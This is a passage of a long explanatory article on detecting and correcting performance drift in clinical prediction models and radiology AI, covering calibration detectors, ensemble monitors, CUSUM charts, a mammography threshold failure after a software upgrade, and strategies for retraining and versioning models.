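new b = b + η × (y − c) × ln(p / (1 − p))

If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 20% and 20 of them have an injury, each of those 20 raises *a* by 0.8η, each of the other 80 lowers it by 0.2η, and the changes cancel out. If only 12 have an injury, the increases total 9.6η and the decreases total 17.6η, so the curve moves down until it is close to 12%. The detector uses a method called Adam to control how quickly the curve moves.

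A simple measure of the error for one patient is |p − c|, the distance between the prediction and the curve. The average over all patients is the integrated calibration index, which Davis and colleagues use to evaluate their models.

An algorithm called Adwin, short for adaptive windowing, then looks for a rise in the errors. It keeps a window of recent errors and, whenever a new one arrives, tries every way of dividing the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it discards the older part, as *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often two averages will differ by a given amount through chance alone. For a single division into n₁ older and n₂ newer errors, all between 0 and 1, it gives:

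threshold = √[½ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × ln(2/δ)]

Here δ is the chance of a false alarm that the user accepts for that division. The threshold falls as patients accumulate, so a small change takes longer to detect than a large one. The inequality assumes independent values, but the errors are not independent because the detector measures them all against the same moving curve, so δ is only a rough guide to the number of false alarms.

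Adwin normally reacts to changes in either direction. Davis and colleagues made it one-sided, so that it raises an alarm only when calibration gets worse. The errors left in the window belong to recent patients, whose records the hospital can use to update the model. This is useful because if the change happened a month ago, refitting on the past year's data would mostly train the model on data from before the change.

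### A predicted risk of 20% and an observed risk of 12%

Suppose a hospital gives preventive treatment to anyone whose predicted risk of kidney injury is at least 15%. The model was well calibrated until the hospital switched to a safer dye for its scans, which reduced the odds of injury by the same proportion for every patient. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a patient's risk fell from 20% to 12%, their odds fell from 0.25 to 0.136, so the new dye multiplied the odds by 0.545. In the calibration curve, a falls from 0 to ln(0.545) = −0.61, and b stays at 1.

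| Predicted risk | Patients | Actual risk with the new dye | Treated by the old model | Treated after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 26.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 200 | 12.0% | Yes | No |
| 5% | 700 | 2.8% | No | No |

The old model flags 300 patients for treatment, but 200 of them now have an actual risk below the 15% threshold. The same is true of anyone with a predicted risk between 15% and 24.4%. Recalibration would spare the 200 patients a treatment that the hospital considers unjustified at their risk. But about 24 of them will still have a kidney injury, so doctors should confirm that 15% is the right threshold before they stop treating the group.

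The model still flags 300 patients, and its AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.75, but the observed-to-expected ratio falls from 1 to 0.61.

The average error across these 1,000 patients rises from zero to about 0.045. With δ set at 0.001 and a very long earlier record, the detector's formula requires about 1,900 patients after the change before the alarm sounds. That takes almost two months if the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, and the curve also takes time to adjust. A threshold that accounts for how much the errors vary could trigger the alarm sooner.

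### Alarms in ten years of surgery

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reported that the detector was highly accurate in tests on simulated data. Simulations are useful because the researchers know exactly when the change occurred. With real patients nobody knows the date, so it is harder to tell whether an alarm was late or false.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues ran the detector on real VA records covering 1.7 million operations. They trained random forests on 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models from 2014 to 2023. When the detector signaled that calibration had worsened, they used a separate test to choose how much to adjust the model.

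| Model | Recalibrations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

A yearly schedule would have updated each model ten times. That would have been too often for the death model, but not often enough in 2020 for the other two, which each needed two corrections that year. All three models also needed a correction in their first year, so it may not be safe to leave a new model unchecked until its first annual review.

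The updates kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy, the share of patients they classified correctly at a fixed threshold. The readmission model regained both calibration and accuracy, but its sensitivity fell below its original level, so it missed more of the patients who would return to hospital.

The researchers also checked the results by race and sex. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients, and updating improved it for both groups without closing the gap. The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three original models. Updating returned this gap to about its initial size in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the mortality model and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

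For pneumonia, however, the original model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Updating the model then improved calibration more for men than for women, which widened the gap again. Men had 91% of the operations, so they largely determined when the alarm went off and made up most of the data for the update.

### Late outcomes, small groups and treated patients

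A CAN score that predicts risk over the next 90 days takes 90 days to check, so drift that began in January would not show up fully until April, even with perfect records. Parikh suggests also monitoring inputs such as missing laboratory tests and telehealth use, which can change well before the outcomes are known. Radiologists face a similar wait for confirmed diagnoses and have tried other ways to monitor their software.

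Running a separate detector for each patient group would keep men's results from masking women's, but drift would take longer to detect. In the example with the new dye, a group with 50 patients a month would need more than three years to reach 1,900 patients. The estimates are also imprecise. When Davis, Dorn and colleagues first tested their death model, the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.34 lower for women than for men, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher. List and colleagues report that even in a national system, VA staff who checked a model of opioid risk had difficulty interpreting results for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and for combinations such as women over 65.

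The feedback loop is the hardest limit to overcome. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that a heart risk model's measured performance can fall just because hospitals use it. The detector would raise the same alarm if preventive treatment, rather than a safer dye, had cut the risk from 20% to 12%. Recalibration would then put these patients below the threshold, doctors would stop treating them, and their risk would return to 20%.

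The kidney injury models did not have this problem, because the researchers ran them on past records and no doctor had seen the predictions. The CAN score guided care from January 2019, shortly before the outcome rate fell. If extra care for flagged veterans had caused that fall, their rate should have dropped more than other veterans' did. Between the 2018 and 2019 scores, the rate fell by about 15% among flagged veterans and 24% among the rest, so the extra care is unlikely to be the main explanation.

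## Checking radiology AI before the true diagnosis is known

The Vanderbilt detector compares predicted risks with what later happened to the patients. In radiology, that comparison may take years. A woman whose mammogram looks clear can have a cancer that nobody finds until her next screening, which in the UK is three years later. For some head scans, no later test ever confirms the diagnosis, and the radiologist's report remains the best available evidence. Dolin and colleagues therefore distinguish testing for changes in patients or images, which a hospital can do without knowing any diagnoses, from testing whether accuracy has fallen, which requires diagnoses.

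Departments usually check their AI by asking radiologists to label a sample of old scans. This takes so much work that the samples are small. Language models can now extract the diagnosis from a written report, which takes less work, but the check still comes after the radiologist has finished with the scan.

### Five models that check a sixth

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, built at Stanford to check AI tools that detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. It assesses each result while the radiologist is still reading the scan. The tools it checks are usually closed products, so hospitals can see their results but cannot inspect the underlying models.

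The monitor consists of five neural networks that, like the commercial tool, classify each scan as showing a bleed or not. The software then counts how many of the five results match the tool's. If the tool flags a bleed and four of the networks do too, agreement is 80%. The networks differ in design, but the researchers trained all five on the same 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition.

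With advice from radiologists, the team turned the count into three levels of confidence in the tool's answer:

| Networks that agree | Tool reports a bleed | Tool reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Increased | Increased |
| Three or four | Similar | Similar |
| One or two | Decreased | Similar |
| None | Decreased | Decreased |

In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey reports that the radiologist sees the level as green, yellow or red. Green means the radiologist can rely on the tool more than usual, and yellow means about as much as usual. Red means the radiologist should set the tool's answer aside and read the scan conventionally, perhaps with a second opinion.

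The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 head scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. These are the results for a commercial tool that the FDA had cleared:

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The tool was wrong on 9% of the scans with full agreement and 35% of those without it, so the count helps identify scans the tool is more likely to get wrong. The study's figures also imply that the tool missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of only 60%, and that its specificity was 96%.

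Bleeds were far more common in this test than in practice, so the team recalculated the results for groups in which 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show one. Carey associates the 30% with emergency patients, but Stanford's own count of 8,935 scans found bleeds in 35% of inpatient scans and only 6.5% of emergency ones. A hospital that chose its thresholds by department would need to get this right. Converting the published percentages into numbers of scans gives roughly the following:

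| Per 1,000 scans | 5% show a bleed | 30% show a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the tool misses | 20 | 121 |
| Missed bleeds marked red | 4 | 23 |
| Correct "no bleed" answers marked red | 14 | 11 |
| Bleeds the tool reports wrongly | 36 | 26 |
| Wrongly reported bleeds marked red | 11 | 8 |
| Correctly reported bleeds marked red | 1 | 9 |

The monitor flags about a third of the tool's false alarms in red, but only a fifth of the bleeds the tool misses. It catches so few missed bleeds because a "no bleed" answer turns red only if all five networks contradict it. If being contradicted by one network were enough, the monitor would catch 78% of the missed bleeds, but it would also mark 45% of the correct "no bleed" answers red. Where bleeds are rare, that would be over 400 of every 1,000 scans.

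Fang and colleagues conclude that for "no bleed" answers, the gain in accuracy outweighs the false alarms only when 30% of scans show a bleed. But they compare the two percentages directly, which treats an unnecessary second look as being as bad as an undetected brain bleed. When 5% of scans show a bleed, a radiologist would look again at 18 scans and could find four missed bleeds, which seems a good use of time. A more serious concern is that the gain may not be real. The calculation assumes that radiologists always reach the right answer on a red scan, and a radiologist who reads every scan carefully might have found those four bleeds without the monitor.

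### When all six models make the same mistake

In 138 of the tool's 592 errors, all five networks agreed with the wrong answer, and the radiologist would have seen a green signal. In 117 of those cases, the tool and all five networks missed a bleed, mostly very faint ones. In the other 21, they reported a bleed because something else, such as a calcium deposit or a tumour, looked like blood.

Five votes would offer much better protection if the networks made their mistakes independently. If each network missed 30% of bleeds (an invented figure), all five would then miss 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the bleeds that the commercial tool had missed. That would be about one scan out of 532, compared with the actual 117. Faint bleeds are hard for every model, and the five networks learned from the same scans. The commercial tool may have learned from some of them too, since its maker does not disclose its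 training data.

A green mark therefore means a missed bleed is less likely, but still possible. If 30% of scans show a bleed, about one in seven of the tool's "no bleed" answers is wrong, compared with about one in 15 of those marked green. A radiologist who hurries through the green scans could miss bleeds they would have found without the monitor.

Shared errors can also hide drift. The team suggests tracking agreement from week to week, since a fall could be a sign that patients or scanners have changed. They did not test this. If a new scanner blurred faint bleeds and all six models began to miss them, agreement would stay high and the method would fail. A hospital can guard against that by having radiologists check some green scans too. The team also proposes training the monitor on artificial difficult cases, which might help with known kinds of error.

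*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race, probably because its training scans did not represent all groups well. A hospital would need a new set of labelled scans to build a monitor for each disease. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to support monitoring as a condition of use.

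### Metadata, image features and prediction scores

It takes less work to check whether this month's scans resemble those on which the AI worked well. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) does this for an AI that reads chest X-rays by combining three kinds of evidence. The first is the metadata stored with each image, such as the patient's age and sex and the angle of the X-ray. The second is a short numerical description of the image, which a neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to produce. The third is the probability the AI gives each finding.

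For every measure, the software compares recent X-rays with a reference set. For numerical measures such as age, it uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative shares at any age. If 30% of the reference patients are under 50 but 45% of this month's are, the gap at age 50 is 0.15. For categories such as sex, the software uses a chi-square test. It then puts the results on a common scale, weights them and adds them into one score. The researchers left out p-values because they found them too noisy to be a consistent measure of similarity.

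Soin and colleagues tested the method on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, using 63,699 images up to 2012 for training, 15,267 from 2013 for validation and 11,509 from 2014 as a simulated stream of new patients. They also introduced drift artificially, and report that the combined score changed along with the AI's AUROC. But in early 2014 the hospital began switching from software that labelled images by reading the reports to radiologists who labelled them by hand, so some of the change in measured AUROC that year could have come from the labels. They also assumed there was no concept drift. Their score would not change if a finding came to mean something different while the X-rays looked the same.

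In the original design, each hospital had to train its own autoencoder. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a successor that replaces the autoencoder with a general model of medical images, which turns each X-ray into 1,024 numbers and needs no local training.

It is harder to tell whether a change in the images does any harm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detection methods on X-rays from before and after covid appeared. It found that accuracy was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images. A hospital that gets an alarm based on image features knows that something changed but still has to find out whether the AI's answers got worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to avoid alarms about harmless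 changes by tracking disagreement between models, much as the Stanford monitor does, and gives a mathematical proof that its method rarely reacts to such changes. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* examines what a hospital is justified in doing when the signals conflict.

### Adding up small changes with a CUSUM chart

All these measures vary a little by chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small changes that persist by adding them up:

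S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how far this month's value lies above normal, in standard deviations. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and S never falls below zero. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. A second chart with the sign of x reversed detects decreases.

Suppose an AI normally flags 10% of the 900 scans a department does each month. The standard deviation of that share is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 900) = 0.01, or one percentage point. Then a new scanning protocol permanently raises the share to 11%, so x is 1 every month. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, S grows by 0.5 a month. It reaches the limit of 4.0 in month 8 and exceeds it in month 9, at 4.5, when the alarm sounds.

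The control charts used in Oregon, with limits three standard deviations from the average, are much slower to detect a change this small. The chance of crossing the upper limit would be 2.3% each month, so the first alarm would take 44 months on average.

Real monthly figures would scatter around 11%, and the CUSUM alarm would come after about eight months on average. If nothing had changed, a single chart would give a false alarm about once in 28 years. A department running 50 charts should expect a false alarm about every seven months.

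Checking more often does not automatically help. With 225 scans a week, the standard deviation is two percentage points, so the same rise gives an x of only 0.5. That equals k, so S has no upward trend. The analyst would have to choose a smaller k and a new limit to match.

### FAMOS and monitoring across hospitals

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used CUSUM charts in a trial at two NHS trusts. The researchers ran past chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI tools. Summary figures reached a shared dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an X-ray arrived.

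The team used the charts to track how often each tool reported each finding, adjusting for the patient's age and sex, and to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. One tool triggered three alarms, for reporting one kind of lung shadowing too often and two changes in the aorta too rarely. The other triggered one, for reporting masses in the centre of the chest too often. The team set two limits per finding, each with about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study, and did not correct for the number of charts. Some or all of the four alarms could therefore be due to chance, and nobody checked whether the tools had become less accurate.

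The software also flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual. Many were badly positioned or showed implants, so the check could be useful for monitoring image quality. But the researchers based the cut-off on the most unusual tenth of these same images. A cut-off set this way would flag nearly 10% of almost any batch, so the number of flagged images is not evidence of drift or stability.

Eight clinicians, four at each trust, also read 180 X-rays apiece over ten sessions and accepted or rejected the AI's output. Acceptance stayed at about 72% at one trust, while the fitted rate rose from about 71% to 83% at the other. No single reader's chart crossed its limit. The paper's abstract suggests that the readers at the second trust were coming to rely on the AI too much, but without the true diagnoses, the researchers could not tell whether those readers had become complacent or had correctly learned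 to trust the tool.

The monitoring results for images and AI findings cover only one trust, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the team had not yet extracted the other trust's data. A hospital that wants to investigate a slow drift needs to keep its monitoring records for much longer than that.

Sharing results is useful, but an average across hospitals can hide a local fault. If ten hospitals of equal size each flag 10% of scans and one of them jumps to 20%, the combined figure rises only to 11%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared separate monitors for each hospital with a central one, using a model that predicts whether breast cancer will disappear after treatment. In simulations using real scans, the separate monitors beat the central one by 1.4% to 10.3% on the F1 score, which combines the share of drifts detected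 with the share of alarms that are correct. When hospitals had no reference data of their own, the best version scored 74.3%.

### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Mia, an AI made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, recommended recalling three times as many women after an equipment upgrade. Researchers in Aberdeen ran it on 55,916 mammograms taken by NHS Grampian's screening service between 2016 and 2019. Because these were old images, its output didn't affect anyone's care.

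Before the upgrade, Mia would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests at Kheiron's standard threshold, whereas the service had recalled 5%. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but the threshold did not suit these machines. Kheiron calculated a new threshold from a sample of local results. Mia's recall rate then jumped on four of the five machines, on different dates.

The metadata explained the jumps. Each one coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

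| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, with the first local threshold | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The machines changed at different times and the human reader's recalls hardly changed, so a sudden change in the women is an unlikely explanation. A count of recalls for each machine would have shown the problem within a month, without any diagnoses.

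Correcting the fault did require diagnoses, and few women with confirmed cancer had been screened since the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply Kheiron with 35 extra cases. Kheiron then set the threshold at 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13% of the women in the test group and found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected. The first human reader recalled 5.4% of the women and found 261 of the cancers.

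Other services could easily have the same problem. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected settings from 498 machines across the UK. They found seven models, with between two and seven software versions in use for each. They did not test how these differences affect AI, but they warn that a hospital sometimes cannot undo an upgrade. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that the best threshold for one AI was 16 on a Philips machine, 30 on a GE machine and 37 on a Siemens machine. Using these thresholds instead of a single one cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%. Google's mammography AI also needed a new threshold when researchers ran it on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

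### When AI reports normal X-rays alone

In all these examples a person still reads the images. Some companies want their AI to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and one, Oxipit, has European approval for a product that does so. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that this would end the usual audit, in which a department looks for discrepancies between reports, because there would be no second opinion to compare with the AI's. Reports of harm are a poor substitute, since staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

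One proposal is for radiologists to read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. A small sample may not reliably reveal a rise in errors. Suppose the AI calls 20,000 X-rays normal each year and misses something important in one of every 1,000. A 5% sample would be 1,000 X-rays. On average it would contain one of the year's 20 errors, but there is a 37% chance it would contain none. If the error rate tripled, the sample would contain about three errors on average, but even at the old rate there is an 8% chance of finding three or more. Radiologists would have to read about 3,000 X-rays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when the rate is one in 1,000.

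A random sample can estimate the error rate over a year or more, but it is too slow to serve as an alarm. The department would also need to count how many X-rays the AI labels normal each day on each machine. Radiologists could read extra X-rays on which a second AI disagrees with the first, but they would need to keep those results separate from the random sample to avoid overstating the error rate.

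UK rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report, so autonomous reporting is not yet legal there. While radiologists still have to read every X-ray, a department could run the AI silently alongside them and compare its "normal" results with all their reports. This would give a much more precise baseline than any later sample could.

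## How changes in a self-updating model are tracked

A hospital that finds drift can switch its model off, adjust it or retrain it. Retraining may restore accuracy, but the new model may produce a different output for the same patient. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of regular retraining in an emergency department and tests whether retraining more often helps.

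### Six years of retraining in Perth

One study tested a model that predicts whether a patient will be admitted, using only what the triage nurse records on arrival. The researchers trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They kept one copy locked, retrained a second every six months and retrained a third every three months, each time on all the records up to that date. The test used past records, so no staff saw the predictions.

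| Average, 2018 to 2023 | Locked | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Daily bed error | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Sensitivity | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| Specificity | 91% | 95% | 95% |

Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted and observed admission rates. To get the bed error, the researchers added up each day's probabilities, so ten patients with a 30% chance of admission count as three beds. They compared the total with the actual admissions and averaged the differences over each quarter. The error on the training data was just 0.04 beds, which is possible only if overestimates on some days cancelled underestimates on others. The measure therefore shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates on average, and its estimate for any given day could be off by more.

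The hospital admitted about 62 patients a day, so the locked copy's predictions were off by about 12% and the retrained copies' by 6% or 7%. Retraining also cut the number of patients wrongly marked for admission from about 13 a day to seven. AUROC barely reflects this benefit. The locked copy averaged 0.875, higher than the 0.860 it had scored on its training data, although its calibration had become much worse.

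Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. The copy retrained every six months had a lead of about half a bed, but this is probably due to chance, because the gap was about as large in the first and third quarters of each year, when both copies had learned from identical data, as in the other quarters.

Quarterly retraining may have added so little because each new quarter was a small part of a growing training set. By the start of 2023, the newest of the set's 28 quarters made up less than 4% of the data. This would also explain why the bed error kept rising in the retrained copies. A hospital that trained only on recent records might gain more from frequent updates, but the researchers did not test that. No retraining schedule could have prevented the errors in the worst quarter, early 2022, because Western Australia had its first large covid wave then, and even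 a model retrained on New Year's Day would have had no data from it.

### From a new intercept to a complete refit

Retraining every parameter is the most thorough way to update a model, but a smaller change is often enough. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tested three updates to a logistic regression that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The original model ranked patients in China by risk moderately well but was poorly calibrated.

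The first update changed only the intercept, the constant that the model adds to every patient's total. Lowering it from −2.465 to −3.119 multiplied everyone's odds of a complication by e^(−0.654), or 0.52. The second update also multiplied all the weights by about 1.34, which spread the risks further apart. With those coefficients, the predictions change as follows:

| Original risk | New intercept | New intercept and scale |
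|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 11.5% | 12.3% |
| 40% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

The first two updates are forms of recalibration, so they hardly change the AUROC. The third update re-estimated every weight separately, which raised the AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.703 but reversed the estimated effect of open-chest surgery. Open-chest surgery raised the odds of a complication by 64% in the original model and lowered them by 60% in the refitted one. The reversal seems more likely to come from a small sample, or from how surgeons chose patients for each operation, than from a real benefit. Someone explaining a patient's high score would have to describe the effect of open-chest surgery in opposite ways for the two versions.

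*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) compared similar updates at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system. The system's calculator predicted whether patients admitted with covid would survive for 28 days. The researchers had fitted it to data from the first weeks of the pandemic, and survival then rose from 77% to 89%. Over the next 25,677 patients, the locked model's average calibration error was 0.119. Updating only the intercept cut the error to 0.021, updating the intercept and scale cut it to 0.016, and a full refit cut it to 0.014. Across a wide range of treatment thresholds, following the locked model would have led to worse decisions than applying the best single policy to everyone.

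After every 500 new patients, the Northwell method checks calibration on the latest 2,000 and updates the model if the error exceeds 0.03. It waits 28 days for each patient's outcome, a delay that is easy to overlook when testing on old records. Triage and palliative care teams used the calculator, but the researchers tested the automatic updates only on past records.

Other comparisons also favour small changes made when needed. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that full refits never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. A Vanderbilt-led study followed a model of kidney injury after heart catheterisation for six years. Monitoring prompted one retraining and two recalibrations, which kept the model better calibrated than retraining it every year, according to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When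 Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. But *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that the best method depends on how much new data there is and how common the outcome is.

A refitted model can also be out of date when it goes live. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if an outcome has become steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five will match the middle of the period. Two remedies are giving recent patients more weight and using continuous learning, also called online learning.

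### Updating after every patient

In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues designed an online method that limits the harm that updating can do. It corrects the original model's output without changing the model itself. The simplest correction uses the same kind of curve as the Vanderbilt detector, in which *a* shifts everyone's risk up or down and *b* spreads the risks out or draws them together. The method starts with a range of plausible values for *a* and *b*, centred on estimates from an initial set of patients. After each outcome, it uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the values that predicted the outcome well.

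Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for patients whose actual risk has fallen to 12%. For simplicity, *b* stays at 1, and the hospital's starting estimate for *a* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 such patients, 12 of whom have the outcome, the revised risk is about 17%. After 1,000 patients and 120 outcomes, it is about 13%. A larger starting standard deviation would speed up the correction but would also make the model respond more to chance variation.

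This basic method assumes that one correction is right for the whole period, so it adapts slowly if the relationship changes again after thousands of patients. The Markov variant assumes that at each step the parameters shift by a random amount with probability α, so earlier patients count for less. After 500 steps there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible histories of when the shifts happened, so the software approximates the calculation.

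The guarantee concerns the average loss. The loss for one patient is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. If a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has the outcome, the loss is −ln(0.2) = 1.61, and if not, it is −ln(0.8) = 0.22. Feng and colleagues define Type I regret as how much higher the updated model's average loss is than the original model's would have been if it had stayed locked. Type II regret compares the updated model's average loss with that of the best series of corrections chosen in hindsight. A model that changes too readily risks high Type I regret, and one that changes too slowly risks high Type II regret.

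For the basic method, the limit on Type I regret is proportional to:

(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d)

d is the number of parameters in the correction and T is the number of patients. With two parameters, going from 500 patients to 5,000 cuts this to about a seventh. The limit holds no matter how the patients change. The Markov variant's limit has an extra term that does not shrink with more patients, so its users have to choose α and the size of the shifts carefully.

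The guarantee applies to the average over the whole period, so an updated model can do worse than the original for weeks. It can also do worse for a minority of patients unless the hospital runs a separate correction for them. The proof requires that the method can return to the original model's predictions, so the hospital has to keep that model running. It also depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate, which they may not be once the model influences care. Being no worse than a locked model is a low standard if the locked model has become dangerous, which is why the second kind of regret matters.

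In simulations with 500 patients, the methods improved calibration and recovered from bad updates. In one test, the correction drew on both the original model and a refitted one that suddenly began learning from only the latest 30 patients. Accuracy fell, then recovered as the method gave the refitted model less weight. In another test, 20% of the patients belonged to a minority group. Correcting for group membership improved the Markov variant's calibration for the minority but worsened it for the majority.

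Feng and colleagues also used data from 108,002 admissions to the University of California, San Francisco's hospitals from 2012 to 2020. The model predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung condition. A score of 0 on the calibration index they used means perfect calibration.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| Original, locked | 0.904 | 1.526 |
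| Original with basic correction | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Original with Markov correction | 0.907 | 0.450 |
| Regularly refitted, no correction | 0.924 | 0.657 |
| Original and refitted, combined by the basic method | 0.924 | 0.429 |

The correction improved calibration, and refitting improved the ranking of patients. The improvement in ranking may have little to do with drift. The original model was trained on only 2,500 admissions, 92 of them with COPD, so almost any model trained on more data should have outperformed it.

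### What a version record contains

A model that changes after every patient could have thousands of versions a month, so the hospital has to log each change to the parameters or save the parameters often enough to reconstruct any prediction. Scheduled updates are easier to track because each version can have a number, which the software stores beside every output. For the earlier kidney injury model that overestimated risk after a hospital switched to a safer dye, the record for the corrected version might look like this.

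| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 4, live from 1 March, replaces 3 |
| Reason | New dye; version 3 predicts too many injuries |
| Change | Intercept lowered by 0.61, other weights unchanged |
| Data | Stored copy of the records used for the update |
| Treatment threshold | 15%, unchanged |
| Frozen test set, old dye | Observed-to-expected ratio: version 3, 1.0; version 4, 1.64 |
| Silent run, new dye | Observed-to-expected ratio: version 3, 0.61; version 4, 1.0 |
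| Way back | Version 3, if the hospital has to use the old dye again |

A frozen test set is data from a group of past patients that the hospital never uses for training. Because the patients stay the same, any difference in the results must come from the model or the software around it. But these patients had the old dye, so the correct update looks like a mistake when tested on them. The hospital also needs data from recent patients to judge whether the new version suits current care.

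Liu, Nesvold and colleagues (2025) ran VIOLA-AI, Oslo University Hospital's brain-bleed detector, on head scans for three months in 2024 (*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model*). Radiologists corrected its errors, and the team kept a record of the training data for each of three numbered versions. The outputs were labelled to show that the tool was not approved for clinical use.

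Version 3 added 40 newly corrected scans to the training data. On the reserved test set, it found all 70 bleeds, one more than version 2, but raised 15 false alarms, up from nine. On the scans from the three-month run, its sensitivity was 90%, up from 83%. The 40 added scans appear to be among the 154 bleeds in that test, in which case version 3 was tested partly on scans used to train it.

The figures also show why recording only a version number is not enough. Version 2's specificity was 94% in one test and 89% in the other, although both used the same 150 scans without a bleed. The same version should give the same answers on the same scans, so something else must have differed, perhaps the alarm threshold. A record should therefore also include the threshold and the programs that prepare the data.

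British general practitioners use a regularly refitted model, QRISK, to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, write that after releasing QRISK2 in 2008 they recalibrated it every year on the latest records. They also changed its inputs, for instance by dividing smoking into five levels instead of two.

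The year in a QRISK2 model's name identifies its version. *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life* used QRISK2-2015, and *Maternal Cardiovascular Risk Assessment 3-to-11 Years Postpartum* used QRISK2-2016. Each used a web calculator with the year in its address, so other researchers can tell which formula produced the scores. If a doctor records only "QRISK 11%" in a patient's notes, a later doctor cannot tell whether a rise to 13% is due to a change in the patient's health or a new version of the model.

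Automatic updates need the same records, and someone has to read them. Levy and colleagues want dashboards that show engineers and other staff what changed in each update. They also recommend that a clinician or developer, ideally both, review the process periodically.

### Running a new version silently, and going back

In a silent run, the new version processes current patients' data, but staff see only the old version's output. This can reveal faults that tests on past records miss. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial at Stanford of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data than on past records. Drift may have contributed, but some data in the research database may also not have been available when the models made their live predictions. The researchers recommend using the silent results for the final decision to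 go live.

A silent run needs to last longer when outcomes are rare or slow to arrive. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a model for six months to predict length of stay, covering 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. A hospital that wants to update its model every three months could not wait that long for each version. It could use a short silent run to check the data and software, then keep running the old version in the background after switching to the new one.

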